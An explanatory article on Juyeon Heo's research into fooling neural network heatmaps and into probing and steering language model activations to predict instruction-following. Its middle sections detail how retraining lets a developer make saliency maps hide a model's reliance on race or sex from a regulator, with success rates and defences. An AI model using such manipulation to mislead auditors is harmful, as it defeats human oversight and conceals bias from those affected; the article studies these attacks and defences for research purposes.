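# Juyeon Heo's research on misleading explanations of neural networks and on what language models know about following instructions

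## Juyeon Heo's career and the signals she tests

Juyeon Heo is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the effort to explain what a neural network does and why. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program performs well on examples. Nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from those numbers, so researchers have built tools that, for example, highlight the part of an image that drove a prediction or estimate whether an answer will be wrong. Heo studies whether people can trust such tools.

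She began with heatmaps for image classifiers. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that further training can make a classifier's heatmaps misleading while barely changing its accuracy. Her two best-known later papers concern language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) looked inside the models for a sign that a response would follow the user's instruction. *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether measures of a model's uncertainty, including the confidence it states when asked, identify the responses that fail to follow instructions.

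### Career

Heo's *CV* (2025) lists a bachelor's degree in global business administration from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, then a master's there in electrical and computer engineering under Taesup Moon, finished in 2020. The 2019 paper dates from her master's. From March to August 2020 she visited Klaus-Robert Müller at TU Berlin, who had helped invent one of the heatmap methods that the paper attacked. After another year in Moon's lab, she started a PhD at Cambridge in October 2021 under Adrian Weller. Her profile at Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab mentions an interest in explanation methods that remain reliable when someone has tampered with the input or the model.

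Both of Heo's language model papers grew out of an internship on Apple's health AI team from March to September 2024. Apple also supports her PhD with funding and a mentor through its Apple Scholars fellowship. Apple lists her under "AI for Health and Wellness", and the University of Cambridge's *Juyeon Heo receives an Apple Scholar in AIML PhD fellowship* describes her aim as trustworthy AI in healthcare. The two instruction-following papers, however, use general writing prompts.

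In June 2025 she became a student researcher at Google in London, with the team that works on the factual accuracy of its Gemini models. Her CV, last updated in August 2025, still lists her PhD as in progress. The index ML Anthology has 16 entries under her name, several of them workshop versions of later papers and none more recent than 2025. Her public positions on AI safety are the ones she argues in her papers.

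### Heatmaps that explain a prediction

Suppose a toy classifier computes an "elephant" score of 3*a* + *b* from the values of two pixels, *a* and *b*. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9, the score is 1.2. The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. Raising *a* by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, so the gradient for *a* is 3. For *b* it is 1. A real network has a far longer formula, and its gradients differ from image to image, but software can compute them for every pixel in a single backward pass.

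A saliency map is a heatmap of how much each part of an input mattered to the prediction. The simplest method, SimpleGrad, colours each pixel by its gradient. In the toy case, this makes *a* three times as bright as *b*.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward through the network from the final score, dividing the score at each step among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed. In the toy example, pixel *a* contributed 0.3 of the 1.2 score and pixel *b* contributed 0.9, so *b* is three times as bright as *a* in the LRP map. LRP can also assign negative values, which mark pixels that counted against the class.

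Grad-CAM works on a late layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse grids that each record where some pattern appears. It weights each grid by how strongly the class score responds to it, then adds the grids together. If one grid responds to a trunk at the top left and has a weight of 2, while another responds to a wheel at the bottom right and has a weight of 0, the heatmap highlights the top left. Heo and colleagues note that because the grids are small, Grad-CAM's maps are much coarser than LRP's. SimpleGrad's maps are fine-grained but noisy.

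SimpleGrad and LRP rank the two toy pixels in opposite orders, but neither is wrong, because SimpleGrad measures how much changing each pixel would change the score, while LRP measures how much each pixel contributed to the score. This makes heatmaps hard to grade. A prediction can be checked against the correct label, but a photograph of an elephant has no label giving the network's true reason for recognising it. The 2019 paper therefore tests something easier to measure, which is whether someone can deliberately change the heatmaps while barely changing the predictions.

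### Activations, probes and AUROC

Heatmaps highlight parts of the input, whereas the first Apple paper examines activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers produces a list of activations for each token. LLaMA-2-chat-7B, one of the models that Heo studied, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. These activations are decimal numbers whose meaning a person can't read directly from the list.

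A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a language model's activations. To build one for instruction-following, a researcher collects the activations from many responses and labels each response as a success or a failure. A fitting procedure then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for successes and low for failures. This doesn't change the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on responses that weren't used to fit it.

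Suppose a model had only two activations, and fitting gave the first a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1. Four new responses might then score as follows.

| Response | Followed the instruction? | Activations | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | Yes | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | No | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | No | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both Apple papers evaluate such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With two successes, A and B, and two failures, C and D, there are four pairs to compare. The success ranks higher in every pair except B and C, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

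AUROC has an advantage over accuracy when failures are rare. If a model succeeds 96% of the time, a detector that labels every response a success is 96% accurate despite catching no failures, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The measure ignores the size of the scores, though, which matters when a model states its confidence in words. If a model gave its confidence as 99% for A, 97% for B, 98% for C and 96% for D, it would rank the four as the probe does and get the same 0.75, even though it was nearly certain about two responses that failed. A user would learn little from those percentages about how far to trust a single answer.

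A probe with a high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about success that a weighted sum can extract, but a probe alone cannot show whether the network uses that information. A probe can also do well by detecting something that is merely correlated with success. If most of the resumes in the data followed their instructions and most of the poems did not, a probe could do well just by telling resumes from poems.

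### The benchmark and models in the Apple papers

That last problem is one reason to separate the task in a prompt, which is what to write, from the instruction, which is a checkable constraint on the writing. Both Apple papers do this. In "write a resume and include these keywords", the resume is the task and the keywords are the instruction. A model can fail at either one while succeeding at the other. Separating them lets researchers vary the task while holding the instruction fixed, or vice versa.

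The prompts come from IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a short program can check. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the documentation for one version of the test, gives a typical example in which the model must summarise the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in more than 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The program counts the words and highlighted sections and searches for commas.

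Grading on IFEval takes little work and needs no human judge or second model, whose own errors would distort a study of errors. But the test is narrow, because it checks only a response's form and not whether its content is true. A 300-word summary with no commas and three highlights would pass even if it made no sense.

Results can be scored by instruction or by prompt, and strictly or loosely. If a response to the Raymond III prompt meets two of its three instructions, it scores two thirds at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level, which requires all three. Strict scoring checks the response as it stands. Loose scoring also checks it with the first line, the last line or the asterisks removed, so that a model is not penalized for opening with "Sure, here it is". Inspect Evals averages all four combinations. Developers do not always specify which score they are quoting, so a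 gap of a point or two between published scores means little.

Heo and her coauthors tested four models: the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Phi-3-mini. Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft had released the models' parameters publicly, so outsiders could read the activations that a probe needs, which they cannot do with a closed model such as GPT-4. The uncertainty paper reports success rates between 54% and 64% for the four models and about 80% for GPT-4, then among the strongest models available.

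LLaMA-2 came out in July 2023 and the other two models in spring 2024, and scores have since risen close to 100%. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. The *IFEval* page of the tracker LLM Reference lists scores published in November 2026 of 96.5% for Sarvam-105B and 96.7% for Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which is smaller than any of the four models Heo tested. Google's 8-billion-parameter Gemma 4 E4B scored lower in the comparison published with *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*, at 87.9% when it had to answer without reasoning first. That is still well above GPT-4's figure in the Apple papers.

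At a success rate of around 60%, the benchmark's 541 prompts yield more than 200 failures for a probe to learn from, but at 95.9% they yield about 22, too few to reliably train a probe on thousands of activations. Anyone repeating the Apple experiments on a current model would need harder instructions or many more prompts.

There is still some reason to predict failures, despite the higher scores. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argued on a conference poster that when a model misinterprets an instruction, a signal of high uncertainty could prompt someone to review the output before it causes harm. Such a signal is useful only if models still fail, and Dong and colleagues found that they do when a prompt's wording changes. They wrote ten variants of each IFEval prompt by rephrasing it, adding a harmless constraint, or changing a detail such as the word count. A model got credit only if it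 passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% in relative terms, to about 78%.

Some of that fall is to be expected, because a model that passed each variant independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. GPT-5 therefore did better than the drop suggests, and its failures probably cluster on particular prompts. Smaller models were more erratic. With Qwen3-8B, an open model of about the size that Heo studied, Dong and colleagues found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many of the test cases fail.

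## Retraining a model so that its explanations mislead, and the defences

Heo and colleagues open the 2019 paper by imagining a company that trains a network to predict who earns a high income, and a regulator who wants to know whether the predictions depend on race or sex. The regulator can measure accuracy on people whose income is known, but might check for bias by looking at a heatmap of the input features. Heo and colleagues trained a small network on a standard income dataset, and its LRP heatmap gave high importance to race and sex. They then trained the network further, penalizing any importance the heatmap gave to those two features. Accuracy stayed essentially the same, but race and sex no longer stood out in the heatmap. A developer could do the same to make a biased model look fair.

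The paper calls this adversarial model manipulation. Earlier attacks on heatmaps altered one image at a time, whereas model manipulation changes the network's parameters and leaves the images unchanged. A single manipulated network therefore gives misleading heatmaps even for images the attacker has never seen.

### How the manipulation works

Ordinary training lowers a classification loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct labels little probability. Model manipulation starts from a finished network and continues training on a different total:

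total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation penalty

The penalty is low when the heatmap is close to the one the attacker wants, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy. Because the heatmap is a function of the network's parameters, training can lower the penalty the same way it lowers the classification loss.

Heo and colleagues designed three penalties for what they call passive fooling, which makes heatmaps uninformative. Location fooling pushes the heatmap towards a fixed target, such as the border of the image. Its penalty is the average squared difference between the heatmap and the target. For example, if a four-pixel image has the heatmap (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and the target is (0, 0, 0, 1), the squared differences are 0.49, 0.04, 0.01 and 1, so the penalty is 0.385. If further training changes the heatmap to (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9), the penalty falls to 0.005.

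Top-k fooling instead lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. Center-mass fooling moves the map's centre of brightness as far as possible from where it was.

Active fooling makes the map highlight the wrong object. The researchers built 1,300 composite images, each a two-by-two grid of elephant and firetruck photographs. The penalty was low when the network's map for "elephant" matched the original map for "firetruck" and vice versa. They computed the classification loss on ordinary photographs, which kept the network accurate while the explanations changed.

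### Results on image classifiers

The main tests used VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three popular networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The fooling success rate is the share of test images whose explanation moved within a preset distance of the misleading target. For location fooling, an image counted as a success if its penalty was at most 0.2. The researchers chose this threshold by looking at maps from different stages of training. It is fairly lenient, since the target for each pixel is 0 or 1 and a map could be off by 0.44 at every pixel and still count.

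The table gives the results of location fooling on 10,000 images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's best guess is correct. The LRP and SimpleGrad maps here come from a late layer of the network instead of from the input pixels.

| Map in the penalty | Network | Top-1 accuracy, before and after | Grad-CAM fooled | LRP fooled | SimpleGrad fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
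| Grad-CAM | VGG19 | 72.4%, 71.5% | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet50 | 76.1%, 74.2% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | DenseNet121 | 74.4%, 73.7% | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |
| LRP | VGG19 | 72.4%, 71.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| LRP | ResNet50 | 76.1%, 73.0% | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| LRP | DenseNet121 | 74.4%, 72.5% | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |

Attacks on Grad-CAM worked well but rarely carried over to LRP, while attacks on LRP often fooled SimpleGrad too. Comparing several kinds of heatmap might therefore show that they disagreed, but this check would be unreliable because transfer varied with the type of fooling. For example, center-mass fooling of Grad-CAM on VGG19 also fooled LRP on 66.3% of images.

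The high SimpleGrad figures for DenseNet121 are hard to interpret because Heo and colleagues give no success rates for the unmodified networks. Some of the SimpleGrad maps might have met the threshold before any manipulation.

Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all 24 manipulated networks. A regulator who had never seen the original network would have no reason to find the new accuracy suspicious.

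Active fooling was less reliable. On 200 new composite images, an attack on VGG19's LRP maps succeeded for 94.5% of the elephant explanations and 95% of the firetruck explanations. The same attack on ResNet50 succeeded for only 34% and 31.5%, and no attack on DenseNet121 exceeded 4%. Some of DenseNet121's maps spread across both objects, which made them less informative but did not swap them.

### Whether the network's reasoning changed too

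If the extra training had changed which parts of an image the network relied on, the new heatmaps might be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested for this on a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had altered with top-k fooling. They removed pixels in order of importance and tracked how quickly the network's score for the class fell.

When they removed pixels in the order given by the original map, the scores of the original and manipulated networks fell almost identically, which suggests that both relied on the same evidence. When they used the manipulated map's order, the scores fell more slowly than when they removed pixels at random, so the pixels that map highlighted mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

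Comparing a heatmap's order with a random order might also catch the manipulation, and it requires only the submitted model and some images. In the income example, a regulator could also change the race and sex in each record and see whether the prediction changes. Neither check requires the original model and its training data, which the paper argues a regulator needs to detect the bias. The paper also reports that adding random noise to the parameters did not expose the fooling.

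SmoothGrad heatmaps, which average the gradient maps of many copies of an image with random noise added to each, were harder to manipulate. On VGG19, the researchers got convincingly misleading maps only after losing around 10% of Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the network's five top predictions. They attribute this to the attacker having to change the gradients at many points around the image instead of at one. However, their penalty used SimpleGrad maps, so an attacker who targeted SmoothGrad directly might lose less accuracy.

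### Why accurate predictions leave the explanations free

Model manipulation is possible because two functions can agree on all the data and still have different gradients. A gradient also measures how the output changes in directions in which real data never vary. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, including Heo's Berlin host, Klaus-Robert Müller, developed this into a theory in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). They describe the 2019 paper as a crucial inspiration.

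Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient exposes the discrimination, because the weight on gender is nine times the weight on income. Now the bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 × income. For every applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity without changing any score. The formula becomes:

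0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes

Both formulas give a score of −0.8 to a woman who has an income of 1 and pays 0.4 in taxes, and a score of 1.0 to a man with the same income. The discrimination is unchanged, but the gradient now makes gender look negligible compared with income and taxes.

Images offer far more room for this trick, because real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Suppose an input has *D* numbers, but real inputs vary in only *d* independent ways. Anders and colleagues proved that, for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target heatmap, another classifier exists that gives identical outputs on all real data but produces a heatmap close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared error between the two heatmaps is at most *d*/*D*. If small colour images with 3,072 numbers varied in only 30 ways, the error would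 be at most about 0.01.

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Anders and colleagues therefore retrained networks that classify small images so that their heatmaps displayed the number 42. Accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. The attack also worked on Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. Averaging alone is therefore not enough to protect a heatmap, although SmoothGrad averages over a neighbourhood instead of a path, and the 2019 test used larger images.

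Their proposed defence removes the part of the gradient that points in directions where the data never vary. In the loan example, this changes both formulas' gradients to roughly (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), so gender again has the largest value. For images, the defence first requires estimating the directions in which the data do vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and Anders and colleagues say it is computationally demanding and difficult for ImageNet.

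### Changed images and more stable gradients

An attacker who can't retrain a model can still change its input. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. CLIP's heatmaps show how closely each patch of an image matches a word, so they don't depend on gradients in the way SimpleGrad does. The researchers altered selected pixels, which shifted the heatmaps towards irrelevant regions but changed the models' predicted probabilities by at most 0.004.

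The shifts were often partial, though. On ImageNet, the overlap between the most highlighted patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means the same patches, so roughly two thirds of the highlighted patches stayed the same. On Flickr30k, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87. Heatmaps for newer models are still open to attack, but these results show less control over them than the paper's word "redirect" might suggest.

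Heo helped develop a defence against changed inputs with two of her coauthors from 2019. A common approach had been to train networks so that the gradients at neighbouring inputs are close in Euclidean distance. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, showed how this can fail. Suppose two nearly identical images have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. Dividing the weights of the network's last layer by ten shrinks the gradients to (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the distance to 0.14. But software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, so the two maps look as different as before.

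Cosine distance avoids this problem because it depends only on the angle between the gradients. Joo and colleagues penalised both cosine and Euclidean distance, since the cosine penalty alone could make training unstable. They tested a ResNet18 on a 100-category subset of ImageNet by adding random noise to images and measuring the cosine similarity between the gradient maps of the original and noisy images. The similarity was 0.790 with ordinary training, 0.913 with the Euclidean penalty and 0.942 with both penalties. Accuracy was 79% with ordinary training and 78% with either defence.

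Most of the improvement therefore came from the Euclidean penalty, despite its flaw. Training with both penalties also took about five times as long as ordinary training. Researchers still compare maps by direction. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) does so, and warns that a network's maps may become most stable only after its accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing. The 2023 method does not protect against changes to a network's weights, so it would not stop the developer in the income example.

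### Guaranteed limits on changes to an explanation

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) is the only one of the three later papers that covers changed weights as well as changed inputs. A defence that survives known attacks may fail against a better one, so the team calculated limits that no attack within a given range can exceed.

The method replaces each number with an interval. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, so its gradient is 6. If an attacker can change each weight by up to 2.5%, the first weight lies between 1.95 and 2.05, the second between 2.925 and 3.075, and the gradient between about 5.70 and 6.30. For a real network, the method carries such intervals through every layer, forward to the prediction and back to the gradient. The resulting range may be wider than necessary,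 but it contains every gradient the attacker could produce. Training can then penalise the width of the range.

Wicker and colleagues tested this on small medical images, with an attacker who tries to make the explanation highlight a corner. Only networks trained with their method received useful guarantees, which covered changes of up to 2.5% in each weight. The training lowered accuracy by 3% for chest X-rays and 5% for skin conditions. For blood cells, it lowered accuracy by 20% but raised the share of images with a guarantee against changed inputs from zero to 73%.

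For a regulator, the main weakness is that a dishonest developer has no reason to stay within the 2.5% range that the guarantee covers. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that there will always be some classifier outside that range with a corrupted gradient. Their method also could not produce useful guarantees for networks as large as VGG16, a slightly smaller version of the VGG19 network that Heo attacked in 2019.

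### Training a model to ignore irrelevant features

An honest developer who found that a model relied on the wrong features would want to fix it. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, studied how to do this when people mark the irrelevant parts of the training images. In one dataset of skin lesions, about half of the non-cancerous images contain a colourful patch, and networks trained in the ordinary way learn to associate the patch with harmless lesions.

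An earlier method penalizes the gradient on the marked pixels. But a zero gradient at each training image means only that tiny changes to those pixels don't affect the prediction for that image. Larger changes still can, unless the training also makes the whole function very smooth, which can reduce accuracy. Heo, Piratla and colleagues instead searched during training for the changes to the marked pixels that most disrupted the prediction, and trained the network to give the right label despite them.

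The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group of images in each dataset. In the plant images, the irrelevant part is the background behind a leaf. In the digit images, it is a decoy beside the digit. The decoy reveals the label during training but is misleading in the test.

| Training method | Plant disease | Skin cancer | Digits with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.8% | 55.9% | 10.5% |
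| Gradient penalty | 68.2% | 60.2% | 46.2% |
| Perturbation | 78.5% | 64.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 76.7% | 67.5% | 95.8% |

Perturbation worked better than the gradient penalty on all three datasets. Combining the two helped most with the decoys, which fill half of each image. With so many irrelevant pixels, the search cannot cover every harmful change, and the gradient penalty reduces the influence those pixels still have.

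In the skin cancer experiment, accuracy with both methods rose from 55.9% to 69.6% on non-cancerous images without a patch, but fell from 79.6% to 70.4% on cancerous images. A clinic might not accept more missed cancers to get fewer false alarms. Marking irrelevant regions is laborious. The method protects predictions only against changes to the marked features, so a developer could still alter the weights afterwards to produce a misleading heatmap.

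## Whether activations predict that an instruction will be followed

In the first Apple paper, Heo and colleagues asked whether a language model's activations show, before it writes anything, if its answer will follow an instruction. When a user asks for a resume that avoids certain words, the model processes the whole prompt before it produces its first word, and the researchers examined the activations at that point. Unlike the models in the heatmap experiments, these models had not been retrained to mislead an observer, so the difficulty is working out what a successful probe has found.

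The paper puts "know" in quotation marks. By its definition, a model "knows internally" if its activations contain information that correlates with success at following instructions. The model doesn't have to be aware of anything, or even use the information when it writes.

### The prompts and the probe

In IFEval, the tasks differ from one type of instruction to the next. To keep a probe from relying on these differences, Heo and colleagues built IFEval-simple, a smaller set of 500 prompts that pairs each of five instruction types with the same 100 tasks. Some of the types require a response to include certain keywords, leave out forbidden ones or use a word a given number of times.

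Heo and colleagues ran their four models on these prompts and fitted a linear probe to each model's activations. The probe's weights define a direction, which the researchers call the instruction-following dimension. Moving the activations along this direction raises the probe's score.

In the paper, "first token" means the model's state after it has read the whole prompt and before it has written any of the answer. The "early" layer is layer 14 or 16, which is close to the middle of a 32-layer model such as LLaMA-2-chat-7B.

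At the first token, the probes predicted success on tasks outside their training data with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the model. On unseen types of instruction, the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.56, little or no better than guessing. This test used only five types, but the probes also failed to generalise in a repeat with 23.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues changed their account of the result before publication. Their conference poster, *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?* (2025), reproduces pages of the submitted draft, in which they inferred from the results on unseen tasks that the dimension "captures a fundamental aspect of instruction adherence". The final paper drops that phrase and reports the failure on unseen instruction types instead. They suggest that each type may have its own geometry inside the model, so a direction fitted to some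 types would not work for another.

### A score based only on the instruction type

In the test on unseen tasks, a probe could score well by recognising the type of instruction and learning how often the model follows that type, without detecting anything about the particular response to come. The same five types appear in both the training and the test prompts, and LLaMA-2-chat-7B followed 86% of the instructions about word frequency but only 19% of those about forbidden words.

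Heo and colleagues publish a success rate for each instruction type. This reference used those rates to calculate how well a probe could predict success from the type alone. Each prompt's score is the success rate of its type, so all the forbidden-word prompts get 0.19 and all the word-frequency prompts get 0.86.

With only those two types and 100 prompts of each, there would be 105 successes and 95 failures, which make 9,975 success-failure pairs. Each of the 86 word-frequency successes outranks the 81 forbidden-word failures and ties with the 14 word-frequency failures. Ties count as half, so these successes contribute 86 × (81 + 7) = 7,568. The 19 forbidden-word successes outrank no failures and tie with the 81 forbidden-word failures, which adds 19 × 40.5 = 769.5. The AUROC is 8,337.5 / 9,975, or about 0.84.

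The table shows the result of the same calculation with all five types.

| Model | Probe, unseen tasks | Score based only on type |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Instruction type alone scores slightly higher than the probe for every model. The small differences don't mean much, since the type-only score uses success rates from all the prompts, while the probe had to predict unseen ones. The Phi-3 figure is also less certain, because the model's published success rates by type average 0.65, while the paper's steering experiment gives its original success rate as 0.71. Still, a score based only on instruction type can match the probe.

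This may undermine the paper's result, depending on how the researchers computed the AUROC. If they pooled prompts of all five types, the probe may have learned only to recognise the type. If they computed it within each type and averaged, recognising the type alone would score exactly 0.5, so the probe must have found differences between prompts of the same type to score higher. The researchers report one score per model, with its spread over random seeds, but don't say which method they used.

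The failure on unseen types could have either of two explanations. The probe may have learned only the success rates of the four types it was trained on, which would not help it predict success on a fifth, or success may look different in the activations for each type. Fitting and testing a probe within a single type would help to tell these apart, but some types would need more prompts, since LLaMA-2-chat-7B produced only about 19 successes on forbidden words.

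The type of instruction is probably easy to read from activations. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 versions of each of several instructions, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", and recorded the activations of OLMo-2 models at the end of the instruction. A linear probe identified the instruction with more than 98% accuracy. These were short question-answering tasks rather than constraints on the form of a text, but nothing suggests that "avoid these words" would be harder to distinguish from "use this word three times".

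### Steering the models

Heo and colleagues' further evidence comes from steering, which they call representation engineering. They took the model's activations after the prompt and added a multiple of the instruction-following dimension:

new activations = original activations + α × direction

In the earlier toy example, the probe's weights were +1 and −1, and the failed response C had activations of 0.6 and 0.1. With α set to 0.2, these become 0.8 and −0.1, and the probe score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The score has to rise because the direction is made of the probe's own weights. The experiment tests whether the model then follows more instructions.

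The researchers steered the last layer, where the results depended less on the exact value of α, and applied the change to every prompt, including those on which the model already succeeded. For comparison, they also steered along random directions. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction.

| Model | No steering | Random direction | Instruction-following dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
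| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3-mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

Steering raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, or about 10 to 30 more responses out of 500. GPT-4's ratings of response quality held steady or rose slightly, so the models were not meeting the constraints by neglecting the task.

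The comparison with random directions makes the effect look larger than it is. For Phi-3, the gap between the two kinds of steering is 11 points, but 8 of those come from random directions making the results worse. The random results for LLaMA-2-chat-13B also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

Heo and colleagues fitted the direction on the full dataset and then steered the same prompts. They report similar but slightly worse results when they fitted it on 70% of the data and steered the remaining 30%. Simple memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the held-out prompts came from the same five types.

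Heo and colleagues also pushed the activations of two models the opposite way. If the direction controlled instruction-following, this should impair it more than a random push would. But they describe the difference from random directions as "not significant".

Steering provides evidence that a probe can't, because it changes what the model writes. If the direction only separated one type of instruction from another, there would be no obvious reason for steering along it to help, so the gains count somewhat against the type-recognition explanation. They don't rule it out, because the probe's AUROC could come mostly from recognising the type even if the direction also has a small useful effect. An overall gain also doesn't show whether steering would work on a new type of instruction.

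A small effect from one layer may also understate how important that layer's information is. Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied the activations from the end of an instruction into a run of the model that had not received the instruction, and measured how much this helped the model reach the right answer. Copying two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. For a question about whether an animal can fly, copying layers 3 and 7 together worked well, but copying either one alone helped much less.

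Other researchers have steered with a separate direction for each instruction. According to *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026), Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues showed in 2025 that steering can improve compliance without further training. They computed each direction by comparing the activations for prompts with and without the instruction. This method doesn't require a signal of success shared by all instructions, which Heo and colleagues failed to find.

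### Rewording the prompt

To investigate what the dimension represents, Heo and colleagues took 20 prompts that forbade certain keywords and varied the familiarity of the task, the difficulty of the instruction, or the phrasing of the prompt. For each prompt and each kind of change, they averaged the activations of five altered versions and subtracted this average from the original prompt's activations. They then measured how closely the difference aligned with the instruction-following dimension.

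Rephrasing the prompt aligned most closely with the dimension. Heo and coauthors conclude that the dimension has more to do with how a prompt is worded than with how hard the task or instruction is. They suggest that this explains why rewording a prompt can help even when its meaning stays the same.

This is weak evidence for a general claim. It covers one type of instruction and two models, LLaMA-2-chat-7B and 13B, and the 7B model already mostly failed to follow instructions of that type. Also, a shift along the dimension changes a probe score, but not necessarily whether the response follows the instruction.

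Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on reworded prompts. Their results suggest that outcomes depend on wording, though some of the variants changed more than the wording.

### Whether a general signal exists, and when it appears

Rocchetti and Ferrara tested whether following instructions depends on one general mechanism. They covered nine kinds of instruction, from character counts and JSON formatting to sentiment and formality, in three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each kind, they trained a specialist probe to separate responses that met the instruction from those that did not. They also trained one general probe on all nine.

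The general probe did worse than most of the specialists. Its average accuracy was 72% in Llama 3.1 8B, against 69% to 82% for the specialists, and 63% in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, against 60% to 84%. That gap alone is weak evidence against a shared signal. A stronger test was to erase from the activations the information that one probe relied on and see whether another still worked. Erasing what the general probe used made little difference to most of the specialists. Some specialists did work on related instructions, however. Llama's topic probe, for example, was 78% to 87% accurate on sentiment and on excluding words.

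This fits Heo and colleagues' finding that their probes failed on unseen instruction types, and extends it to newer models and to instructions about meaning as well as form. Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that some probes may detect something other than compliance. In Qwen, text written without any instruction often produced a stronger signal along the probe's directions than text written to follow one.

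Rocchetti and Ferrara's finding about timing appears to contradict the Apple paper. Before the response began, the probes' accuracy was close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve. It rose to between 85% and 95% during the response and peaked at the end. The researchers conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write and plan little beforehand.

But Rocchetti and Ferrara ran each model over a fixed set of texts, collected from four language models and existing datasets, instead of having it write its own responses. They made half of the examples failures by pairing a prompt with a correct answer to a different one. For example, a 20-word sentence that correctly answered one prompt became a wrong answer to a request for five words. A probe applied when the model has read only "write a sentence with 5 words" could not do much better than guessing, because the prompt doesn't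 indicate which sentence the researchers will attach. This would be true even if the model's activations perfectly predicted whether its own answer would follow the instruction.

The experiment therefore does not test Heo and colleagues' claim about a model's own upcoming answer. The results from during the response still provide evidence about whether a model's activations reflect whether a given text meets an instruction.

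### Predicting success on other kinds of question

Questions with right and wrong answers give better evidence about whether activations predict success before a model answers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) had models answer maths and coding problems, then trained probes on the activations from just before each answer. They compared the probes with predictors that used only the text of the question, such as its length or the words in it. Heo and colleagues report no such comparison, which would help show whether their probe had learned more than the prompt's type.

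When Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each maths problem once, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the question's words and 0.67 for its length. The researchers averaged their maths scores over three datasets, so telling an easy dataset from a hard one did not raise the probe's score. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe did worse than question length, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.73.

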